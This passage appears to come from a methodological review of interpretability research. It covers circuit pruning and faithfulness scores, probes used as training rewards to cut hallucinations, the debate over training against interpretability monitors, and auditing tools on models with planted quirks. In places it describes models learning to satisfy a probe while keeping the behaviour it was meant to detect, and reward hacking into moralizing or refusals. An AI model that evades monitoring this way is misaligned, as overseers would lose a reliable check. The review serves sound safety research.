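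Another of their measures moved in the opposite direction. They tested how well a circuit still worked when each node could take only two values, which would make the node easier to describe as on or off. The results were noisy, but circuits generally tolerated this restriction better in models with more nonzero weights.

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the comparison on three language tasks, counting nodes instead of edges. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The training doesn't directly limit how many nodes a task uses, so node counts are better evidence of simpler circuits than edge counts are.

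### Checks on the unpruned model

Gao and colleagues also removed each circuit and left the rest of the network intact. Performance on the task collapsed, so those nodes were necessary for it. This check doesn't depend on circuit size, but it removes nodes in the same way as the pruning and doesn't show what they do.

The researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and tested their descriptions by changing individual activations. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where it determines which mark comes next. The circuit uses only nine of the 41 connections between its main components and the rest of the network.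 The description therefore covers what these components do in this task, but they may do other things elsewhere.

The best evidence comes from a circuit that decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. The researchers concluded that it detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If so, a long nested list should lower the average and make the model close too few brackets, while unmatched brackets in a comment before an ordinary list should make it close too many. Both inputs caused the predicted errors, and the researchers confirmed the first result on the unpruned model.

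Long lists might confuse a model for many reasons, and dense models of similar ability also failed on them. But the sparse model's errors closely followed the strength of the channel said to hold the average, and the misleading comment is a more specific test than the long lists. An error in the pruning could not have caused the unpruned model to fail as predicted. However, the evidence covers only one circuit, which the researchers had chosen for its apparent simplicity.

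Two related papers avoid pruning. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* describes an automated system that uses a language model to explain individual weights across the whole training distribution, rather than on one task. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of nonzero weights in sparse models have such explanations, a far larger fraction than in dense models. It also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, but training guarantees those zeros, so the figure for nonzero weights is more informative.

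### Pruning that finds the wrong circuit

Drori's replication also found that pruning can produce a small, readable circuit that the intact model doesn't use. The model had learned to continue sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she". Drori then pruned it for a nonsense task, in which the correct next word was "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. A circuit of about 30 nodes performed the nonsense task with more than 95 per cent accuracy, while the real task needed about ten nodes. The nonsense task works like the sham signals in the image question-answering experiments, and it shows that a pruned circuit's low task loss is weak evidence that the intact model used that circuit. Earlier studies had found similar results in networks with random weights.

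Some nodes also changed roles. One responded to men's names in the original model. After pruning, it responded to women's names with the opposite sign. In another circuit, the original model used attention to find the name, while the pruned circuit attended equally to every word. This still worked because the remaining components responded mainly to names.

Another experiment tested whether the circuits generalized like the original model. Each sentence contained two names, and the correct pronoun matched the first. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man and a woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name. On new sentences with two people of the same sex, the original model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have relied on this shortcut. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting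 points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on the new sentences.

Held-out sentences of the original kind would not have revealed this, because both rules give the right answer on them.

Layer normalization contributes to the problem here too. Pruning leaves fewer nodes writing to the model's internal state, which weakens the signal, and the final normalization scales up what remains. A few nodes can then produce a confident answer that originally required many. When Drori held the scaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. They generalized better in one model but worse in another, so this change does not fully correct the error.

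Drori switched from replacing removed nodes' values with averages to replacing them with zeros because zeros usually gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues used averages, so their circuits may have fewer of these faults. But they acknowledge a stricter test, in which a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has in normal use, and their early results suggested this test was much harder to pass. Drori's results count against this pruning method rather than against training sparse models.

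### How researchers find and score ordinary circuits

Most circuit research uses models that were not trained to be readable. In one standard task, a model is given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". To find the circuit, researchers replace the signal on a connection between two components with the signal from another prompt and measure how much the answer changes. A method called ACDC removes the connections whose replacement changes the answer least. EAP estimates these effects with a gradient, EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points, and Edge-SP learns through training which connections to keep.

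Researchers usually score the finished circuit by replacing the signals on all the other connections and comparing its answers with those of the intact model. The same kind of intervention therefore often selects the circuit and grades it. One common faithfulness score is

F = −(average over prompts of KL(p_model ‖ p_circuit))

where the two p's are the probabilities that the intact model and the circuit give to each possible answer. KL is the divergence used in saliency guided training, so a perfect circuit scores zero and others score below it. If the model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, and the circuit gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the KL is about 0.037.

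The score depends on what replaces the missing signals. Resampling uses values from another prompt, mean ablation uses an average over many prompts, and zero ablation uses zeros. All three can give the remaining components unusual inputs, much as deleting words gives a classifier unfamiliar text.

### When the worse circuit scores higher

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether F can rank the worse of two equal-sized circuits above the better one. They judged a circuit's behaviour by Q, the share of 100 held-out prompts on which it gave the same answer as the intact model. For a task about years, Q instead measured whether the answer was a later year. They calculated F on 100 other prompts and defined a misranking as a case where F ranks the circuit with the lower Q above the other.

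Their controlled experiments used no discovery method. They started with known circuits for four tasks in pretrained language models and ten tasks in small synthetic models. For each task, they replaced either one component of the circuit or 5 to 75 per cent of its components with components from outside it. They generally made 30 versions at each level, all the same size as the original circuit. When resampling supplied the missing signals, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs on the pretrained-model tasks and 0.7 to 16.3 per cent on the synthetic ones.

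They then ran the four discovery methods with 30 random seeds per task and 100 discovery prompts per seed, separate from the prompts used for F and Q. The table shows the percentage of pairs misranked on the four pretrained-model tasks and, in brackets, the average loss in Q in percentage points. Geng and colleagues compared only circuits from the same method and task.

| Discovery method | F with resampling | F with mean ablation | F with zero ablation |
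|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9 (1.8) | 23.1 (2.6) | 44.1 (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 (1.1) | 46.2 (1.5) | 37.6 (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6 (0.9) | 25.2 (1.3) | 39.9 (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 (2.0) | 18.8 (4.3) | 42.9 (11.8) |

With ordinary resampling, F ranked the circuit with worse held-out behaviour as the better one in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs. Memorizing the discovery prompts can't explain this, because the comparison already used held-out selection, the usual remedy in brain imaging.

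But most of these errors were small. Q is based on 100 prompts, so an average loss of one or two points means a different answer on one or two of them. If two circuits were equally good, chance would often separate them by that much, and F would rank the apparently worse one higher about half the time. In the controlled experiments on pretrained models with resampling, 333 of 2,879 misrankings led to a loss of at least five points.

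F and Q can also rank circuits differently when neither is wrong. Suppose the model gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Circuit A gives them 0.49 and 0.51, and circuit B gives them 0.95 and 0.05. A is much closer to the model's probabilities (a KL of 0.007 against 0.69), but only B gives the higher probability to the same answer as the model. F therefore ranks A above B, while Q does the reverse. Someone who wanted to explain the model's uncertainty would be right to choose A.

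The errors under zero ablation are harder to dismiss. In the controlled experiment on the years task, F misranked 53.4 per cent of pairs, and the circuits it wrongly ranked higher scored 25.5 points lower on Q. Part of this disagreement comes from the design, because Q always used resampling, even when F used zero ablation. Still, a researcher who scored circuits only with zero ablation could choose one that does far worse under another common intervention.

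Two other faithfulness scores misranked circuits at similar rates, and sometimes all three ranked the same worse circuit above the better one. All three use the same runs of the same altered network, so their agreement is weak evidence that the ranking is right.

To test whether the altered signals caused these errors, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misrankings that had appeared on both sets of prompts. They restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations for each case, and checked the successful ones on held-out prompts. This reversed F's preference in 96 cases. The circuits had not changed, so the preference depended on what surrounded them. But a search this broad might also reverse many correct rankings. Running it on correctly ranked pairs would show whether restoring signals corrects errors specifically or changes rankings in general.

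Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that Q measures behaviour, and that two mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gives an example with transcoders, which researchers train to stand in for parts of a model so that they can trace its computation. In a toy model with a known sequence of logical steps, the transcoders could replace the sequence with a sum of one-step rules. This sum matched the model's behaviour but obscured how the model produced it.

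### How much circuits change with the data

Finding a single circuit also doesn't show how much the next one might differ. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation with the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling error. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. They then ran EAP-IG on each dataset to find a circuit, repeating this for three tasks and three language models.

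They compared circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72 per cent of their connections, which is less alarming than the index might suggest. On average, the circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on 44 per cent of inputs, so many were poor explanations even apart from their instability.

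Much of the variation comes from differences between prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured each connection's effect exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP's gradient estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over more prompts reduces the error. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean. Strong connections should therefore stay in the circuit when the prompts are resampled, while those near the cut-off move in and out. Méloux and colleagues accept that there may be a stable core that their index misses because it counts every connection equally.

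Equally defensible choices also changed the result. In one case, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections with almost the same error. The circuits' Jaccard index of 0.086 implies that they shared only three connections.

Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting stability, and tentatively suggest an average index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples as a minimum.

### Selecting connections by bootstrapping

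Researchers can also use the bootstrap to choose a circuit. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, did this in their entry to a competition for circuit-discovery methods. They noticed that 6.5 to 9.1 per cent of connections, in the two cases they examined, appeared to help the model on some samples of the data and to hurt it on others. To filter out such connections, they calculated EAP-IG scores on ten resampled datasets and formed the interval

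μ ± 1.96 × σ/√10

from the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the ten scores. They kept a connection only if the whole interval lay beyond a threshold.

This interval is probably too narrow. The spread σ of bootstrap scores is an estimate of the sampling error, so dividing it by √10 understates the error by a factor of about three. Suppose a connection has a mean score of 0.10, a σ of 0.12 and a threshold of zero. The interval above runs from about 0.03 to 0.17, so the connection passes. Without the division, the interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.34, and the connection fails. Resampling the same data more often would narrow the published interval further without adding information.

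The competition used two scores based on how faithfulness changes as a circuit grows. One rewards circuits that perform the task well, and the other rewards circuits that match the whole model, including parts that hurt its performance. On the validation data, filtering improved the performance score in all six combinations of model and task, but worsened the matching score in four. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used filtering only for the performance score, together with a new way of assembling the circuit.

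They chose this combination using the validation data and then evaluated it on separate test data. Its average gain in the performance score fell from 0.15 on the validation data to 0.02 on the test data. It beat the standard method in five of the six combinations on the validation data and tied in the other, but did worse in two on the test data. Reporting only the validation results would have greatly overstated the benefit.

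Bootstrapping can reduce errors caused by the particular prompts in a dataset, but it can't remove errors in the gradient estimate or the replaced signals, because these are present in every resample.

### Different circuits, one computation

Unstable circuits may matter less if they all do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied a task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C again, and must continue with D. They grouped tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data, and added a mixed control group. They ran ACDC three times on each of the five groups in each of five models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

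The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were larger. These differences did not show that the model copies rare words by a special mechanism, because connections found in only one band also helped with tokens from the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The researchers also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. Even circuits from repeated runs on the same band differed, though they carried out the same computation.

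Redundancy could explain this. If either of two connections is enough, ACDC can remove one and keep the other, and small differences in the data may determine which one it keeps. The list of connections then varies even though the model has only one way of doing the task.

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by direct ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Their method detected the difference in these models, but it could still miss very small differences between bands or differences at particular positions in the text.

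They also found an error in a common way of scoring circuits. Many researchers keep every outgoing connection from each component in a circuit, including those the discovery method rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected connections. Much of the score can therefore come from parts of the model that the published circuit leaves out.

Drori's experiment with two names shows that instability isn't always harmless. Those circuits also came from one model and one task, but some followed a rule that the model did not use, which showed only on sentences unlike those used for pruning. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested each circuit on the other bands as well as its own. This is a much better reason to treat their circuits as equivalent than similar scores on the discovery task would be.

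## Probes used as training rewards

Researchers usually fit a probe to a finished model and leave the model unchanged. Some now use a probe to train a language model, rewarding outputs that the probe scores highly. Running a probe costs far less than paying a person or running a large model that looks up facts, and the probe can use information in the activations that doesn't appear in the model's answer. But this training raises the same score that researchers might have used to check the finished model.

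### From labels to rewards

At the interpretability company Goodfire, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, false claims that a language model presents as fact. They worked with Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Their method has four steps:

1. Gemma answers the questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable Google model, picks out about 5 million checkable claims and checks each one twice with web searches. It labelled 23 per cent of them unsupported.
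2. For each unsupported claim, Gemma writes a short follow-up that stands by the claim, retracts it or corrects it. Gemini grades the retractions and corrections. Only 15 per cent of the corrections fixed the error, while 69 per cent of the retractions withdrew the right thing.
3. The researchers train four probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's labels. Two of them find claims and estimate whether each is false. The other two, the reward probes, score retractions and corrections.
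4. A copy of Gemma, called the student, goes through 360 steps of reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher rewards more likely. The student writes answers, the first two probes flag suspect claims, the student writes several follow-ups to each, and the reward probes score them.

During training, the researchers fed the student's text to a frozen copy of the original Gemma and applied the probes to that copy's activations, never to the student's own. They also used the frozen copy to grade whether each follow-up was legible and specific. Follow-ups that failed received no reward or a small penalty.

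### What the 58 per cent consists of

On 999 held-out questions, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma. This system is more than the trained student. The probes keep running while the student writes. When they flag a claim, the student makes 32 attempts at a follow-up, the reward probes help choose one, and it goes into the text before the student continues. Averages over three runs show where the reduction comes from:

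| | Unsupported claims per answer | Part of the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | |
| Student, writing without interruption | 15.8 | 10% |
| Student, with follow-ups placed in the text | 9.6 | 35% |
| The same, after counting resolved claims | 7.4 | 13% |

The last row subtracts the false claims that the student fixed or retracted, and adds back the true ones that it wrongly changed.

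Much of the largest part of the reduction comes from the setup, not the training. *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account on Goodfire's website, reports that the original Gemma achieved a 24.9 per cent reduction from inserted follow-ups alone. When resolved claims were also counted, the untrained model with the same probes reached about 31 per cent. The trained student also reached 31 per cent when the researchers recorded its follow-ups but kept them out of the text.

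Writing less explains little of the improvement, since answers with inserted follow-ups averaged 59 claims, compared with 64 for the original Gemma. Choosing from 32 attempts also added little, since the published figures imply a reduction of about 57 per cent with a single attempt.

The main argument for probes is that they cost less. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 training steps with Gemini would have cost $344,064 in search fees alone, about 90 times the $3,818 in computing time for their reward system. The estimate for their system leaves out the cost of the labels. Checking each claim twice, in batches of ten, and grading some 660,000 follow-ups took about 1.65 million requests. At the same fee per request, the labels would cost roughly $58,000, and Gemini scoring would then cost only about six times as much as probes for a single run. The labels are reusable,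 so the saving grows with each further run.

### Who graded the result

Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the training labels and also graded the final result, using the same prompts and settings for the main steps.

| Step | What performed it |
|---|---|
| Labelling claims and follow-ups | Gemini with web search |
| Rewarding the student | Probes trained on those labels, applied to the frozen Gemma |
| Choosing among 32 attempts | The same reward probes, applied to the student |
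| Grading the final answers | Gemini with web search |

Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that most labels are "internally consistent by construction". They checked more than 500 random examples by hand, repeating the web searches, but do not report how often they disagreed with Gemini.

One of their randomly chosen examples shows how a shared standard could matter. In a medical answer, the student invented a car crash on a particular motorway as a cause of severe blood loss. Its follow-up replaced the crash with general causes such as internal bleeding, and Gemini graded the error as fixed. A stricter grader might call that a retraction, because the student replaced a specific false claim with a safe, general one. If Gemini's labels favour such replacements, the probes will reward them and the final grading will count them as successes, on both old and new questions. The researchers partly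 guarded against this by capping the reward for corrections that an extra check found too vague.

The 10 per cent improvement in uninterrupted writing depends least on Gemini's standard for a good follow-up, because the reward probes scored only the follow-ups, not the student's main text. The 13 per cent from resolved claims depends on that standard entirely. Without inserted follow-ups, resolved claims account for about 21 of the 31 percentage points, so that smaller total depends on the standard more heavily. Every part of the result depends on Gemini's fact-checking. If Gemini tends to reject some kind of true claim, the probes learn to flag such claims, and removing them counts as an improvement.

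Sharing labels with the grader does not guarantee a large gain, though. The researchers also fine-tuned Gemma directly on the labelled follow-ups, without reinforcement learning, and Gemini graded it the same way. With the same probes and inserted follow-ups, that model reached 39 per cent, and its uninterrupted writing did not improve. This was a single run, and reinforcement learning may still have exploited Gemini's errors more thoroughly than fine-tuning did.

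Gemini's final grading exposed a flaw in the reward. When the probes wrongly flagged a true claim, the original Gemma maintained it between 29 and 43 per cent of the time, while the trained student almost never did. The reward for maintaining a claim was always zero. The researchers had trained the reward probes only on follow-ups to false claims, so the probes had no examples of a true claim wrongly withdrawn. The final grading counted these wrongly withdrawn claims and deducted about one per answer.

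This tendency sometimes ruined an answer. After describing the real legal case *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, the student wrote that it knew of no such case and kept interrupting itself for the rest of the text. About 3 per cent of answers went wrong in a similar way.

Independent fact-checkers could estimate how much of the 58 per cent is real by grading a few hundred answers from the original and trained models, without knowing which model wrote which. Training a student on probes fitted to shuffled labels would also show how much of the gain depends on what the probes learned, much like the sham signals for image models.

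### Why the probes might resist exploitation

Prasad and colleagues give two reasons to expect that their student will not simply learn to fool the probes. First, a small probe can fit a limited set of labels in fewer ways than a large reward model can. Some of the large model's many possible fits fail on unfamiliar text, where reinforcement learning can exploit them. Second, the probe builds on concepts that the original model has already learned.

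The correction probe has about 8 million weights by a rough count, far fewer than a language model used as a judge but about 2,000 times as many as a linear probe on one layer of Gemma. Limited capacity also has a disadvantage. If good corrections differ from bad ones in a complicated way, a small probe may rely on a simpler clue, such as confident wording, which a student could easily learn to produce. Comparing probes of different sizes under the same amount of training would show whether this disadvantage outweighs the benefit of limited capacity.

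The second reason is that the probe reads a frozen copy, so the reward depends only on the text that the student writes. The student can't raise it by changing its own activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same design for a model that writes training tasks, and gives the same reason.

Freezing the copy keeps training from changing how the text is read, but training can still make the text worse. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applied a reward of this kind to harmful answers. With extended training, the answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores. The paper concludes that researchers must assess the quality of the text separately from the usefulness of internal monitoring. Prasad and colleagues also say that further training might change their result. After 360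 steps, their student's scores on ten standard benchmarks were within about two points of the original's, which is good evidence against broad damage up to that point.

The researchers report that choosing among 32 attempts worked equally well whether the probes read the student's activations or the frozen copy's, which they present as evidence that the probes still worked after training. The chosen follow-ups resolved about 55 per cent of correctly flagged claims in both cases. But a single attempt by the trained student already resolved 52 per cent, so even much less accurate probes would have lowered the result by only about three points. For the original Gemma, choosing from 32 attempts raised the figure from 17 to 31 per cent, which left far more room to detect a difference.

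The smaller gain after training is not surprising, because the student had already learned to write follow-ups that the probes score highly. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* describes a related problem, in which a probe can classify held-out examples well yet give nearly the same reward to everything the current model produces, leaving the model almost nothing to learn from. High held-out accuracy is therefore not enough to predict whether a probe will work as a reward.

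### The argument over keeping a test in reserve

Goodfire's plans drew criticism shortly before the paper appeared. *Goodfire and training on interpretability* repeated a common warning in AI safety that optimizing a model against an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique. It also said Goodfire's broader approach seemed different from simply penalizing whatever a detector finds, and asked whether that difference was enough.

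The main objection is that training on a model's activations may leave researchers with no independent evidence for checking it afterwards. If they train only on its behaviour, they can still examine its written reasoning or its activations for signs of trouble. Goodfire replies that its probes still worked on the trained student, which it calls an encouraging first sign that training need not spoil interpretability as a "test set". The 55 per cent comparison is weak support for this, for the reason given above, but the two probes that flag false claims provide better evidence. When they were applied to the student's activations, Gemini judged 85 to 88 per cent of the claims they flagged to be false, although they missed about two-fifths of the false ones. The training had not rewarded the student for changing what these probes detect.

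*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* defends this kind of work by arguing that all training optimizes an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and that whether activations are a worse target than behaviour is an empirical question. Because training tends to find the easiest way to raise a reward, a probe only has to be harder to fool than the intended behaviour is to learn. The post also expresses doubt that interpretability is yet reliable enough to serve as a final test, which would mean there is less to lose by training on it.

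In the discussion below the post, a reader objected that this puts the burden of proof the wrong way round, because companies might adopt any useful method until someone showed that it hid bad behaviour. The author answered that there is more than one way to test model internals, so if one kind of probe fails, another kind or a different tool may still work. This is a reasonable answer if researchers decide which tools to reserve before training starts. Otherwise, they could keep trying tools afterwards until one gave a reassuring result.

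### Training against a toxicity probe

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested whether probes still work after a model has trained on them. They asked a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training to reply to toxic online comments. A separate classifier based on RoBERTa labelled each reply as toxic or not. They then trained a linear probe on 500 replies to predict this label from the average activation in one layer.

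In one experiment they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies. For each comment, the original model wrote five replies. The one with the lowest toxicity score became the preferred reply y⁺, and the one with the highest became the rejected reply y⁻. Training then reduced

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability the original model gives it, β is a constant and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Wehner and Fritz compared pairs chosen by the text classifier, by one probe and by ten probes.

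The metric for each probe was its AUC, the chance that it scores a random toxic reply above a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Held-out probes were fitted on separate data before the model was trained, and retrained probes were fitted on the trained model's activations.

| Pairs chosen by | Toxic replies | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, retrained probes |
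|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

Toxicity fell from 23 per cent in all three cases, and it remained easier to detect after training on probe scores than on classifier scores. Wehner and Fritz suggest that learning to distinguish the paired replies helps preserve the features that the probe uses. This is speculative, because the probe does not appear in the loss. Its scores determined the pairs beforehand, and training then used only the text, as it did with the classifier's pairs.

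In the table, the retrained probes did worse than the old held-out ones after training on the classifier's pairs, which suggests noise. With enough data, a new linear probe should do at least as well as an old one of the same kind, so the 0.770 probably reflects too few good training examples as well as any change in the model. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and describe the results as noisy.

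The RoBERTa classifier that graded the replies for toxicity also labelled the probes' training data and selected the pairs in the first row. This overlap could explain the classifier's small advantage, but so could chance, because the gap is three or four replies out of 100.

In a second experiment, the probe was part of the loss. Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on toxic comments, which would normally make it more toxic, and minimized

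L = L_text + λ × p(h)

L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next word, p(h) is the probe's estimate of whether the activations h are toxic, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Fine-tuning raised toxicity from 22 per cent to 38 per cent without the penalty and to 35 per cent with it. This time the probes gave no advantage in detection. Held-out probes had an AUC of 0.957 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.943 to 0.947 after training with the penalty. Relative to ordinary fine-tuning, the AUC of the probes used in training dropped somewhat more than that of the held-out probes, but retrained probes reached 0.957 to 0.973.

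In other studies, some models trained against a probe have learned to satisfy it without losing the behaviour it was meant to detect.

### What a retrained probe can check

A probe retrained on the new model with new data is a better grader than the one used in training, because it won't necessarily share the errors specific to the old probe's weights, which training may have exploited.

A probe can also become outdated even if nobody trained against it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The score of a probe fitted to the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell only to 0.792. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from using an old probe on a changed model. Without the refitted probe, a researcher could mistake this drift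 for a loss of information.

*It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training* predicted that refitting would usually work after training on a frozen probe. It raised the concern that if the probe were refitted every hundred steps or so during training, each new probe would give the model another target, and the information might eventually become unreadable. Early evidence is more encouraging. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refitted the probe from scratch after every update and found that a linear probe could still detect the harmful signal.

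A retrained probe has the same design as the old one. In the toxicity study, both were linear, used the same layer, averaged activations over the whole reply and were trained on RoBERTa's labels. If training had led the model to replace open insults with sarcasm that RoBERTa rates as harmless, measured toxicity would have fallen, and a retrained probe would have learned to classify the sarcasm as harmless too. Its AUC could still have stayed near 1, because its predictions would have matched RoBERTa's labels. Retraining makes the new probe's artefacts less correlated with the old probe's, but not independent of them.

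A low AUC is also ambiguous, because the information may be gone or may remain in a form that a linear probe can't use. A nonlinear probe or a different kind of tool could help distinguish these cases. Human labels would remove the dependence on RoBERTa.

Some studies use the same probe to train a model and to grade it. *Drop the Act* (2026) trained a probe to detect "performative" reasoning, the steps that a model writes for show. The frozen probe helped control training, and the paper's performativity ratio is based on how many steps the same probe still flags. The probe had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99 on held-out text from the original model, but that can't show whether it remained accurate on text written to satisfy it. Grading the trained model's reasoning with the separate method that produced the probe's training labels would be a better test, and also grading it with a retrained probe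 would take little extra work.

An outcome outside the model, such as success at a physical task, is a more independent check than any probe because it does not depend on how anyone reads the activations. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* scored a robot's possible actions using features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many simpler components. Choosing actions by this score raised it far above what random choices achieved, but the robot did not succeed at its tasks more often. Honesty and toxicity have no such simple outcome to measure, which is partly why researchers use probes for them.

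### Testing tools on models with planted quirks

Researchers can test an interpretability tool against a known answer by training a model to have a particular quirk and checking whether the tool discovers it. This test is less independent than it looks, even though the tool has no part in the training, because the researchers also choose how to plant the quirk, and some methods leave traces that are much easier to find.

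Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They built 61 models from OLMo2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, each with one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. Six of their seven training methods added the quirk to a finished model through example conversations, invented documents or preference pairs, with or without unrelated data. The seventh, integrated training, changed or added less than 2.5 per cent of the preference data in a stage of the model's normal training.

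A stronger quirk might be easier to find however it was planted, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until models with the same quirk showed it about equally often on a set of validation prompts. On 435 separate test prompts, almost all the models were within six percentage points of the integrated version. The exception was the OLMo cake models trained on documents, which showed the quirk in 23 to 24 per cent of replies, compared with 31 per cent for the integrated model. The researchers also had another language model try to guess each quirk from ordinary outputs alone, and they excluded the submarine models trained on documents because it guessed their quirk too well.

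The tools' results still varied widely:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. They led to the correct quirk 41.1 per cent of the time on average, but only 10.8 per cent of the time for integrated models.
- Steering adds the difference between the quirky and original models' activations while the quirky model writes, which can exaggerate the quirk. Integrated models had the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for every quirk.
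- The logit lens translates activations into probabilities for words. In the last layer of the OLMo submarine models, the share of probability on relevant words ranged from 3 per cent after integrated training to 69 per cent after training on conversations alone.
- The Jacobian lens, a version of the logit lens adjusted for earlier layers, also varied widely between training methods. The two are identical in the last layer, so they are not fully separate tests.
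- Sparse autoencoders found almost nothing on unrelated prompts. Only one of twelve models scored above the noise level, and only just.

Of the two submarine models at the ends of the logit-lens range, the one where the quirk was about 20 times less visible showed it in 81 per cent of replies, and the other showed it in 75 per cent. A benchmark built only from models like the second would have made the logit lens look excellent.

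The researchers also trained 96 clean models of the other architecture, most on replies from the quirky models and the rest on replies from models merely instructed to show a quirk. Activation oracles succeeded only 16.3 per cent of the time on the models trained on the quirky models' replies. This may be because the quirky models' original training data had an unnatural style that left its own traces, while their replies were more ordinary. If so, the tools are partly detecting the training data's style in the usual test models.

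No training method was consistently easy or hard for every tool and quirk. Adding unrelated data did not reliably hide quirks, although earlier work had found that it did. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, the added data clearly lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. Shuffling the order of the training data barely changed the cake models' scores, so chance in training probably doesn't explain the larger differences.

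The study also used the same model to create data and grade results. Gemini 3 Flash generated or rewrote much of the quirk data, measured how often the quirks appeared and judged what the tools had found. Szablewski and colleagues checked its judgements of quirk strength against labelled replies, and it was right 89 to 99 per cent of the time. They estimated the noise level for the tools by applying each quirk's judge to models with a different quirk. An error common to all the models could shift every score, but it would not easily explain a twentyfold difference between two models. They also reported scores from each model's best layer, which inflates the scores a little, much as choosing the best voxels does.

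These were small models with harmless quirks, and larger models might give different results. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each tool on models built in several ways, with quirk strength matched and reported. Their tools also did best when they could compare the quirky model with the original, which someone auditing a commercial model often doesn't have.

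## Fixing the analysis in advance and testing it on untrained networks

Researchers who grade a trained network have to choose an explanation method, a layer, the share of the input to delete and the cut-off for a good result. If they make these choices after seeing the scores, they are using the same data to choose the analysis and to report its result, even if the grading method is unrelated to the one that shaped the network. The best-known measurement of how much such choices matter comes from brain imaging.

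### Seventy analyses of one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, gave 70 research teams the same fMRI scans of 108 people making risky decisions. Each team had up to 100 days to test nine hypotheses predicting activity in particular brain regions and answer yes or no to each. The teams used their usual methods, and no two analyses were the same.

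On one hypothesis, 84 per cent of teams answered yes. On each of three others, 6 per cent did, and on the remaining five, between 21 and 37 per cent did. On average, 20 per cent of teams disagreed with the majority; the maximum possible is 50 per cent. At least four teams found support for each hypothesis, so someone who wanted a positive result on any of the nine could have got one with an analysis that a real laboratory uses.

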